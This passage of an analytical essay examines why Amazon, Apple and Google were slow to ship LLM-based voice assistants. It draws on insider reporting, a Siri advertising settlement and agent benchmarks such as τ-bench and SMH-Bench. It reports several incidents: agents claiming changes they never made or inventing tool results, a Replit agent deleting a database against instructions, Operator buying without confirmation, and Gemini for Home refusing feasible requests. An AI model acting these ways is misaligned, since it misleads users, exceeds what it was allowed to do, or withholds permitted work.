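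Apple postponed the Siri upgrade again in February 2026, probably too soon for Google's help to have made much difference. Apple had failed to deliver the personalised features in the 19 months before it turned to Google, but released Siri AI to the public about eight months after. This is the best evidence that weak models held Apple back, though Apple was also rebuilding the rest of Siri at the time, so better models may not be the only reason for the release.

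Weak models could delay an assistant, but they don't fully explain the delays, because Google had a strong model and still struggled to make its assistant dependable. It released Gemini on phones quickly, but it took years to retire the old assistant and spent the spring of 2026 repairing alarms on its speakers.

### Divided teams

Before Amazon's latest layoffs, Alexa's division had 10,000 employees, split into large domains such as Home, Music and Shopping, each with hundreds of people and its own vice president. According to Goldman, each domain wanted the new model to be good at its own tasks. If the Home team fine-tuned the model on requests about lights and the Music team then fine-tuned it on requests for songs, the model got worse at lights. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. A scientist on the Home team said that finding a balance among 12 domains was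 "almost a lottery". Many months passed with little progress.

The former employees also described a late start. In mid-2022 a senior data scientist gathered evidence that generative AI would soon matter a great deal, but could not persuade his directors to change their plans. After ChatGPT appeared that November, executives pressed staff for ideas through the Christmas holidays. Another scientist complained that managers set impossible deadlines of two days or a week. Former employees thought Amazon put its cloud business first, particularly Bedrock, a service that lets other companies build products on language models. Amazon disputed that Alexa had become a lower priority.

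One manager came to believe that Amazon would have to run two systems for a while, one for Alexa's old functions and one for the new ones, but superiors said to "burn the bridge" with the old Alexa. Apple did run old and new halves of Siri together, and that failed too, so Amazon's problem may not have been simply a management mistake.

Goldman's sources, more than a dozen people, had left Amazon, some in layoffs, and may have had grudges, but their stories broadly agreed. Some of the problems they blamed on rivalry were also technical. Luu Tran, the Alexa+ engineer, described fixes in one area causing trouble in another, even when the team was changing prompts and not training the model. Any company that puts dozens of functions behind one model is likely to run into this. Amazon's structure probably made the problem slower to solve, since each domain had to work out its own arrangement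 with the central model team.

At Apple, the complaints were mostly about leadership and priorities. According to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting published with extracts from *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, as far back as 2014 colleagues could not convince Craig Federighi of AI's importance. Executives also disagreed about which outside chatbot to connect to Siri. John Giannandrea, then head of AI, preferred Gemini because he had privacy concerns about OpenAI, but Apple sided with its corporate development team and chose ChatGPT.

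Priorities may have lengthened the second part of Apple's delay. When Robby Walker told his staff about the postponement in March 2025, he said Apple had commitments to other projects that were "potentially more timeline-urgent" than the Siri features, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Siegler's *Siri's Quixotic Swim to Hawaii*. Walker doubted that Apple would meet even its new target. By August, Federighi was telling employees that people were taking no project more seriously than this one.

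Apple was also losing AI staff. The Financial Times counted around a dozen who left for rivals between January and August 2025. Ruoming Pang, the executive in charge of Apple's models, went to Meta that July. These losses probably had little to do with the March 2025 postponement, since the best-known departures came afterwards. But they may have slowed work on the version Apple planned for March 2026 and made Google's offer more attractive.

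There seems to be much less insider reporting about Google, so it is hard to judge how well Google organised the work. But Gemini for Home had trouble with alarms and lights, as Alexa+ did, and nobody has had to blame conflict between departments to explain it.

### Announcing too early

A product counts as late only if its maker promised it sooner. Apple promised its Siri upgrade in a June 2024 video, when, according to Bloomberg, it had only a barely working prototype. Walker told his team that the delay was especially "ugly" because Apple usually shows people its plans after the work is done, but this time "we showed people before."

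Amazon's demonstration in September 2023 was premature too. One former employee told Goldman that the new Alexa later failed to meet Amazon's "go/no-go" criteria for release. Both companies were under pressure to show something. Microsoft's chief executive had reportedly called the existing Alexa "dumb as a rock", and Apple needed to give people a reason to buy the iPhone 16.

Early announcements explain why the delays were so visible, but not why the software was unreliable or why the work took so long. They may also have harmed the work somewhat. Apple chose its awkward two-part Siri because it seemed the quickest way to release the new features, and it might have rebuilt Siri sooner if it had made no public promise. Failing to release Assistant with Bard hurt Google less, because customers soon got something similar.

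### The settlement over Siri's advertising

Apple's promise also led to a lawsuit by buyers of recent iPhones, who said that Apple had advertised a fully working Siri that did not yet exist and that they had overpaid as a result. The Landsheft v. Apple plaintiffs' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a consumer survey, expert estimates of the overpayment, and a review of tens of thousands of pages, including internal communications about when the features would be ready. Apple staff also gave sworn testimony. The two sides signed a settlement on 5 May 2026, before the court decided whether the buyers could sue as a group.

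The terms below come from that motion and from the *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which the US District Court for the Northern District of California filed on 17 July.

| Term | Detail |
|---|---|
| Fund | $250 million, none of which returns to Apple |
| Eligible phones | All iPhone 16 models then on sale, iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 15 Pro Max |
| Eligible buyers | US residents who bought one in the US between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, and not to resell it |
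| Number of phones | About 37 million |
| Payment | $25 per phone, which may fall, or rise to a maximum of $95 |
| Liability | Apple admits none, and the court has made no finding |
| Final approval hearing | 29 September 2027 |

The fund would come to less than $7 a phone if it were divided among all 37 million, even before lawyers' fees. It can pay $25 on at most 10 million phones, or 27% of the total, so the advertised payment depends on most buyers not claiming. Payments would reach $95 only if buyers claimed for fewer than 7% of the phones. The court thought this unlikely, because the settlement administrator would notify buyers widely. The order's timetable gave buyers until about the end of November 2026 to claim.

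Five of the named plaintiffs objected that some buyers had much stronger claims than others and that the settlement should have separated them. The court disagreed, on the grounds that the Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone.

The settlement does not establish that Apple misled anyone and does little to explain why the features were late, but it does show that the promise cost Apple money. Amazon was probably less exposed to this kind of claim because it had offered a free preview on speakers people already owned, whereas Apple used its promise to sell new phones. Fortune (2026) reported a separate suit, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, alleging that Apple's AI delays cost investors billions of dollars. In June 2026 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, acknowledged that Apple Intelligence had "not yet delivered on everything we promised".

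### The cost of running the models

Money could have been a reason to wait. Goldman wrote that Alexa reportedly loses billions of dollars a year, and a large language model costs more to run than the old software. Amazon said in 2024 that customers used Alexa tens of millions of times an hour. At 20 million an hour, that is about 175 billion requests a year. To use invented costs as an illustration, an extra tenth of a cent per request would add $175 million a year, and an extra cent would add $1.75 billion. A company facing costs like these might hesitate to give the service away. Chatbot subscriptions bring in money from the heaviest users, while most Echo owners had paid once for a cheap speaker.

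Yet Amazon's postponements were reportedly due to problems with accuracy and speed. Amazon then included Alexa+ in Prime at no extra charge, which would be surprising if cost had been the main obstacle. Apple doesn't charge for Siri AI either. It reportedly pays $1 billion a year for Gemini, or about 50 cents for each of its more than two billion active devices, though only recent devices can run Siri AI and the fee may not include server costs.

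Cost had a clearer effect on who got which features, since Amazon and Google both reserved some for paying customers. Cost and speed are also hard to separate, because smaller models are both cheaper and faster. Amazon's engineers saved both money and time by sending easy requests to small models.

### Privacy

Apple's privacy rules limited its engineers in two ways. Apple does not train its models on users' private data or their interactions with its products, so it had to train them on public, licensed, purchased and artificial data and data from special studies. It also promises that requests handled on its Private Cloud Compute servers are never stored or visible to anyone, including Apple. The personalised Siri had to read people's email, so Apple could not send difficult requests to another company's ordinary servers. To run its largest model on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres,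 Apple first had to extend Private Cloud Compute to them, with help from Nvidia and Google. That must have taken some time, but Apple has not said how much.

The limit on training data probably mattered less than it seems. Amazon had years of customers' requests, and Mihail Eric, the former Alexa scientist, called its users a "mind-boggling user data moat". But most of these requests were short commands, so Amazon's engineers had to generate artificial dialogues to teach a model to converse, which Apple could also do.

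Privacy cannot explain the delays at all three companies. Google already stores Gmail users' email, so letting Gemini read it was a smaller step than giving an assistant similar access would have been for Apple. Yet Google's assistants still had trouble with basic household commands.

### Rules on where Apple could release Siri AI

The disputes in the European Union and China came at the release stage. Apple had a product ready but did not launch it in either place, at least on iPhones.

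In Europe the argument is about the Digital Markets Act, which Apple blamed when it withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads there. Apple Watches don't get it either, because the watch version needs a paired iPhone.

The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says it is "incorrect" that the Act stopped Apple. It says the Act lets Apple introduce new products if other developers get equivalent features, with the user's consent. According to the Commission, Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply and asked only for an exemption of at least 18 months. The Commission says granting one would have been illegal and might have entrenched Apple's position before rivals could compete. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European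 Union rollout* (2026).

Apple says it did propose a plan, the Trusted System Agent, and the two sides seem to be describing the same one. Siri AI would have been available at once, and other assistants would have caught up gradually. Apple considers that schedule cautious, but the Commission sees it as a head start of a year and a half. Regnier also said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met the EU's own privacy and security standards.

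The Act did not ban Siri AI, but Apple could not lawfully release it on the terms it wanted. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Waiting was Apple's decision, though an understandable one.

Apple's security argument is harder to assess. Greg Joswiak, an Apple executive, said that an outside assistant with Siri's access could read all of a user's messages, delete photos and act inside apps without the user's knowledge. But *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on the Mac, where outside software has long had much more freedom. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, explains that this is because the Act does not cover the Mac's operating system. Apple might reply that the Mac is already open, so Siri AI adds little to what other programs can do there, whereas opening the iPhone would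 create a new danger. That is a fair reply, but Apple's restriction matches the law's coverage exactly.

Tim Cook discussed the Siri AI launch with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, on 30 June, and both sides called the talks constructive, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). In mid-August, Siri AI still had no launch date for European iPhones.

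Amazon and Google show that European law did not keep new assistants out in general. Amazon opened Alexa+ to customers in five EU countries in the spring of 2026. Google faces the same access rule as Apple, and in January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must open Android to rival AI services. The proposed measures would let those services send email through the user's preferred app or order food, as Gemini can. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, expected a binding decision by 27 July. Google had already released Gemini on Android phones in Europe by then, so people could use it while Google argued about access.

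China requires official approval for generative AI services. Apple Intelligence accidentally went live there in March 2026 without that approval (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple did not plan to offer Siri AI in China when iOS 27 came out.

| Limit | Did it slow development? | Did it restrict where Apple released Siri AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No training on private data | Perhaps a little | No |
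| Requests stay on the device or on private servers | Probably | No |
| EU access rule | Little sign of it | Yes, on iPhones, iPads and watches |
| Approval in China | Little sign of it | Yes |

American customers waited until September 2026 for the personalised Siri, even though neither the EU's rule nor China's approval process applied to them. Regulation therefore does not explain the original delay, though some of Apple's engineers must have spent time on the Trusted System Agent.

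### Starting without old customers

Many employees who left Alexa feared that more nimble companies such as OpenAI would overtake it. Goldman notes that those companies had no old system to work around and no existing features to protect. ChatGPT's voice mode shows how much easier it could be to build a voice assistant without those constraints.

OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT's voice mode in May 2024, a month before Apple showed the personalised Siri. The company planned to let a small group of paying users try it in late June, but postponed the trial by a month. OpenAI said it needed to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, and to prepare its systems to serve millions of people while still responding in real time. The first users got the new voice mode at the end of July, and OpenAI began giving it to its other paying subscribers in late September.

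OpenAI was also late, partly for reasons similar to Amazon's. But its delay was about a month, and it went from demonstration to wide release in a little over four months, while Amazon took 18 months to reach even its first customers.

ChatGPT's new voice mode was a very different product, though. It held conversations but did not have to switch off lights, set alarms or search email, and no one had spent ten years relying on it for those things. A user who disliked it could go back to typing.

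Google's Gemini app for phones also took about four months from announcement to release. Google is much older and larger than OpenAI and had an assistant with hundreds of millions of users to protect, but at first it offered Gemini alongside that assistant, not as a replacement. The similar timing suggests that a company's age and size mattered less than whether its new product had to take over the old one's work. Google's progress slowed once Gemini had to take over from the assistant.

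Newer companies have also had trouble with agents that take actions. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a Meta director's inbox, had no existing customers to disappoint, and the people who install such an agent presumably expect some risk. Apple and Amazon could not assume that someone asking for an alarm would accept the same risk. Better models, calmer management and a later announcement would probably have saved both companies months, and Apple perhaps a year, but the companies would still have had to make their new assistants as dependable as the old ones at the tasks people already used them for.

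## What do the delays show about the gap between chatbots and dependable agents?

Amazon, Apple and Google have not published how often their new assistants succeed, and the causes that they and their former employees give for the delays are hard to separate. Independent tests help with both problems. Since 2024 researchers have tested language models as agents in simulated shops, call centres and homes. These simulations have no old software to preserve, no rival departments and no launch date, so failures there probably come from the models and the way developers use them.

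### How researchers test an agent

Researchers can test a chatbot by asking it questions and marking the answers, but to test an agent they also need a system it can change. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and many later tests have copied its design.

The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026), which uses the same test. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Another language model plays the customer, who might want to return one item and exchange another. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order, follow the shop's written rules and call the right tools. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state it should be in. An agent that confirms a change without making it fails, so the test catches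 the kind of false report that Del Rey got from Alexa+ about Spotify.

Yao and colleagues also ran each task repeatedly and measured the chance that an agent would succeed in all *k* runs, which they called pass^k. GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, completed fewer than half the tasks. Its chance of completing a shop task in all eight runs was below 25%.

The best models now complete more than 80% of such tasks, according to Sierra, which created τ-bench and sells customer-service agents. Sierra has therefore made harder tasks. In τ-Knowledge, released in March 2026, an agent for a bank has to find the rules it needs in a knowledge base. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try and 9.3% on four tries in a row. If its failures had been random, it would have completed only 0.4% of the tasks four times in a row, so it must have done some tasks nearly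 every time and others almost never. Even when Sierra gave it the right documents, it completed only about 40%. By mid-May the best score without that help had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres, one of the researchers.

These tests also have faults. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and a Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, withdrew the results of an agent whose instructions contained examples from the test. A difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

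### The same tasks by phone

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) turned 278 of the text tasks into phone calls. A language model wrote the caller's lines and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. In the realistic version, software added accents, street noise, coughs and gaps in the audio, and the caller sometimes interrupted. The tools and the scoring stayed the same, so the results can be compared with those for text.

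In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in the realistic version.

The companies' voice models are different from their text models, so this was not a test of one model in two forms. GPT-5 could also reason as long as it needed before replying, which a voice agent cannot do without leaving the caller in silence. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason first, completed 54% of the tasks, only three points more than the best voice agent did on clean audio. Much of the gap seems to have come from thinking time rather than sound.

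The researchers then examined 91 failed calls, choosing tasks that agents could complete under easier conditions. The agent was at fault in 77 of them. It reasoned wrongly in 29 and misheard in 26. In another 12 it made something up, and in one call it said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. Many calls failed at the identity check because the agent could not take down a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out.

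Voice agents have improved quickly on this test. The dates and scores below come from Sierra's *τ-voice*, by Ray and colleagues, and from a leaderboard figure quoted in *Joi-Bench-Task*, by He, Zhao and colleagues (2026).

| Date | Voice agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.0 | 30% |
| December 2025 | xAI's Grok Voice Agent | 38% |
| April 2026 | xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67% |
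| October 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 | 84.7% |

Sierra credits the April jump to a voice model that could reason. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a different method, in which a text model such as GPT-6 Astra does the reasoning for GPT-Live-1. In fourteen months, voice agents reached roughly the score that the best text models had in the spring of 2026.

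### Different calls, lower scores

A high score on one set of calls does not carry over to another. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice models on banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and deliveries, and on guiding a pedestrian through a city. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 came first with 49%, although it had completed 67% of Sierra's tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 came second, completing 43% of the tasks on a single try and 21% on three tries in a row. The models misheard about one spoken credential in six, which made it hard to confirm who was calling.

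Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed about 1% of the tasks, although it took turns in conversation fairly well and was the best at ignoring background distractions. A listener might have rated it above models that completed far more. The result does not apply to Alexa+, which draws on more than 70 models, but it shows that pleasant conversation is weak evidence that an agent can complete tasks.

He and colleagues tested five voice agents, including GPT-Live-1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, on requests closer to those people make at home or in the car, on subjects such as cooking, travel and running a household. For a single request, the agents called the right tool with the right details at the first attempt in 97% to 100% of cases. When the user made several requests at once, the agents got every call right in only 64% to 89% of cases.

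Users also changed their minds while the tools were still running. The table gives the average share of cases in which the agents reported every result the user still wanted.

| What the user did after making five requests | All wanted results reported |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 80% |
| Asked to hear one result first | 68% |
| Withdrew a request | 74% |
| Added a request | 59% |

When the user had withdrawn a request, GPT-Live-1 still read out the result 60% of the time. Grok and Gemini sometimes made up results for tools that had not finished. When the user interrupted a report with a question, the agents always answered it but went back to the report only 49% of the time, despite instructions to do so. Each condition had only 20 cases per agent, so the figures for individual agents are rough. GPT-Live-1 was also working with GPT-5.6 Terra, an earlier text model than the GPT-6 Astra that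 OpenAI used in its own tests.

### Simulated homes

*SMH-Bench* (2026) is a set of 1,100 written requests in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Software carries out the model's commands and checks that the right devices, and no others, changed. The paper tested 13 models in two set-ups. The table shows the set-up with the better average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, and Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough that it might run on a phone.

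| Type of request | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control | Turn on one device | 94% | 69% |
| Several devices or conditions | Turn on the fans in every humid room except the hallway | 84% | 46% |
| Vague | "The dining room feels like a steamer" | 92% | 72% |
| Scheduled or triggered | Turn on the stair lights when something moves | 64% | 21% |
| Follow-up | Change or replace an earlier request | 89% | 65% |
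| Remembered preference | Set the air conditioner "the same way as before" | 86% | 57% |
| Question about the home | Ask about the state of the devices | 88% | 76% |

Gemini handled a vague complaint about the heat almost as well as a plain command but failed more than a third of the scheduled requests, the reverse of what one would expect from the older assistants. Alexa+ has had similar trouble. One user's lights were supposed to turn off in ten minutes and never did.

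Even a 94% success rate on simple control would be poor in a real home, where ten requests a day would mean a failure every day or two. Everyday requests are probably easier than the test's, which include awkward wording and crowded homes, but they are also spoken, which makes them harder. Newer models would probably do better than the ones tested.

A home assistant should refuse impossible requests, such as dimming a lamp that can only be on or off. *HomeBench* (2025) tests models on both valid and impossible requests. The model gets a list of rooms, devices and what each device can do, and must either choose the right command or return an error. A model that always tries something will do well on the valid requests but badly on the impossible ones. Gemini for Home has made the opposite mistake, refusing its owners' requests for tasks it could do.

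Bhosale and colleagues tested a related case, travel tasks in which the right outcome was usually to change nothing. The four more capable models made more tool calls than necessary in over 70% of those conversations, and in those cases they made 2.6 to 3 times as many as the task needed. Many of the extra calls may only look something up, but they still take time, and a voice assistant has little time to respond.

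### Measuring reliability separately

An average score does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They used a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and working with files.

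They scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. No successes also score 1, because the agent fails consistently. A request that never works is easier to live with than one that works three times in five, because users can learn to avoid it. That is how people got used to the old Alexa.

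Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, deliberately broke some of the tools, and asked each agent how confident it was. They combined consistency, robustness to such changes, and the accuracy of the agents' confidence into one reliability score. Across 15 models released over 24 months from early 2024, this score improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

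The models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. That weakness matters more for a voice assistant, since members of a family will not all phrase a request the same way. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But newer models were noticeably better at judging how likely they were to be right, which could help an assistant decide when to ask.

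The evidence comes from two sets of tasks. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results may understate what the best models can do now. The researchers left harmful actions out of the combined score because an average would hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also says that most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

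### Why coding agents got there first

By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. It seems odd that an assistant built on similar models can still turn on the wrong lamp.

Coding agents do not fail tests much less often than home assistants do. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks that include producing programs, mathematical proofs and engineering designs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 83.8% of version 2.1, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% average in the simulated homes, and 33.8% of the harder version 3.0. The two kinds of agent differ most in what happens after a failure.

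A programmer can write tests that show whether code works, and an agent can try again if its code fails. Suppose an agent gets a task right 60% of the time, and the tests let through one in ten wrong attempts. Then 64% of attempts pass (60% right and 4% wrong), so if the agent retries until the tests pass, the result is right about 94% of the time. This takes fewer than two attempts on average.

Testing also explains how an agent can get through a day of work. With even a 1% chance of error at each step, an agent would almost certainly make a mistake over hundreds of steps, but it can run the program, see the error and correct it before going on.

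In Bhosale and colleagues' test calls, GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43% of the tasks on a single try. With three tries and a perfect check of whether each had worked, it would have completed 66%. Only 21% of the tasks would have worked three times in a row.

A voice assistant can confirm that a lamp is on, but not that it's the lamp the user meant. Similarly, an alarm set for 5am instead of 5pm will go off as set, with no error to detect. Only the user can tell that these are mistakes, and an assistant that asked about every request would be tiresome. The assistant also has very little time to try again, whereas a programmer can start a job and come back later.

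Programmers usually read a coding assistant's output before they use it. Rabanser and colleagues think this review is why coding assistants spread despite their mistakes. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

The advantage disappears when a coding agent works directly on a live system. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit agent that deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent that once bought something without the user's confirmation. Like voice assistants, these agents took actions with real effects before anyone had checked them.

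### Is it closing as models improve?

One explanation for the delays is that the models of 2023 to 2025 were not good enough and newer ones are. The rise from 30% to 84.7% on Sierra's calls is strong evidence for this. Apple's release of Siri AI within months of turning to Google's models is also consistent with it.

On Sierra's calls, the failure rate fell from 70% to about 15% in fourteen months, or by a factor of just over four and a half. If it kept falling by that factor every fourteen months, voice agents would pass 99% success in about two more years. The pace may not hold, though. The last failures are often the hardest to remove, and at such low failure rates, mistakes in the test itself would start to matter.

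GPT-Live-1 came close to the text models on Sierra's calls, but in another test it often read out results that users had told it to forget. Rabanser and colleagues measured only small gains in dependability, which suggests that models become dependable more slowly than they become capable.

### Is deployment the slow part?

Another reading is that the models are mostly ready, and that the slow work is connecting them to other software, deciding what they may do, and persuading people to rely on them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and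 Kapoor set out the broader view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

Much of the record fits the argument of Kapoor and colleagues, though they do not discuss voice assistants. Apple depends on app developers to connect their apps to Siri AI, and Amazon has to add partners to Alexa+ one by one. A better model would not supply the missing connections. Google's changeover on phones also took a long time, even though its models were among the best.

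They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and its performance on open-ended ones. On the open-ended side, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Household requests don't fit neatly into either group. It is easy to test whether a lamp is on, but only the user knows which lamp they meant.

The simulations are the main evidence that deployment alone is not to blame. In SMH-Bench, every device worked and the models had permission to use all of them, but the strongest model still failed 36% of scheduled requests. Companies would still have that problem after finishing all their integrations.

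### Did only the old assistants have this problem?

It is also possible that the trouble was specific to companies replacing an old assistant. In that case, a newcomer could build a dependable voice agent without a comparable delay. ChatGPT's voice mode, which was only about a month late, might seem to support this.

The tests are strong evidence against old code as the explanation for the failures. The simulated shops and homes have no old code, yet the agents in them falsely claim success, lose track of requests and mishandle schedules, as the released assistants do. A new company that promised to run people's homes would have the same problems.

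It is more useful for explaining the delays. The same failure rate can count as a success for a new company but be a reason to postpone for a company whose customers have relied on its assistant for years.

### What three companies' histories cannot prove

The delays at Amazon, Apple and Google are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. All three companies were responding to ChatGPT with models of roughly the same generation, and Apple ended up relying on Google's. If the limits of those models held up one company, they probably held up the others too.

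Between March 2025 and September 2026, Apple also replaced Siri's leader, its main models and much of its design. Any of these changes could have made the release possible, and there is no way to test them separately. It is also unknown what Amazon would have released if it had used Claude from the start.

Delay itself is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini for Home met its target and still had trouble with alarms.

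The tests isolate the models, but they use simulated customers and models that any developer can rent, and none of the scores above is for Alexa+, Siri AI or Gemini for Home. OpenAI advises developers to follow a request through the whole system, from what the user meant to what changed and what the system then told the user. A company could find out how much of the trouble comes from the model by doing this twice with the same spoken requests, changing only the model and keeping the same tools, connections and rules. Amazon, Apple and Google may well have run such comparisons, but they have not published them.
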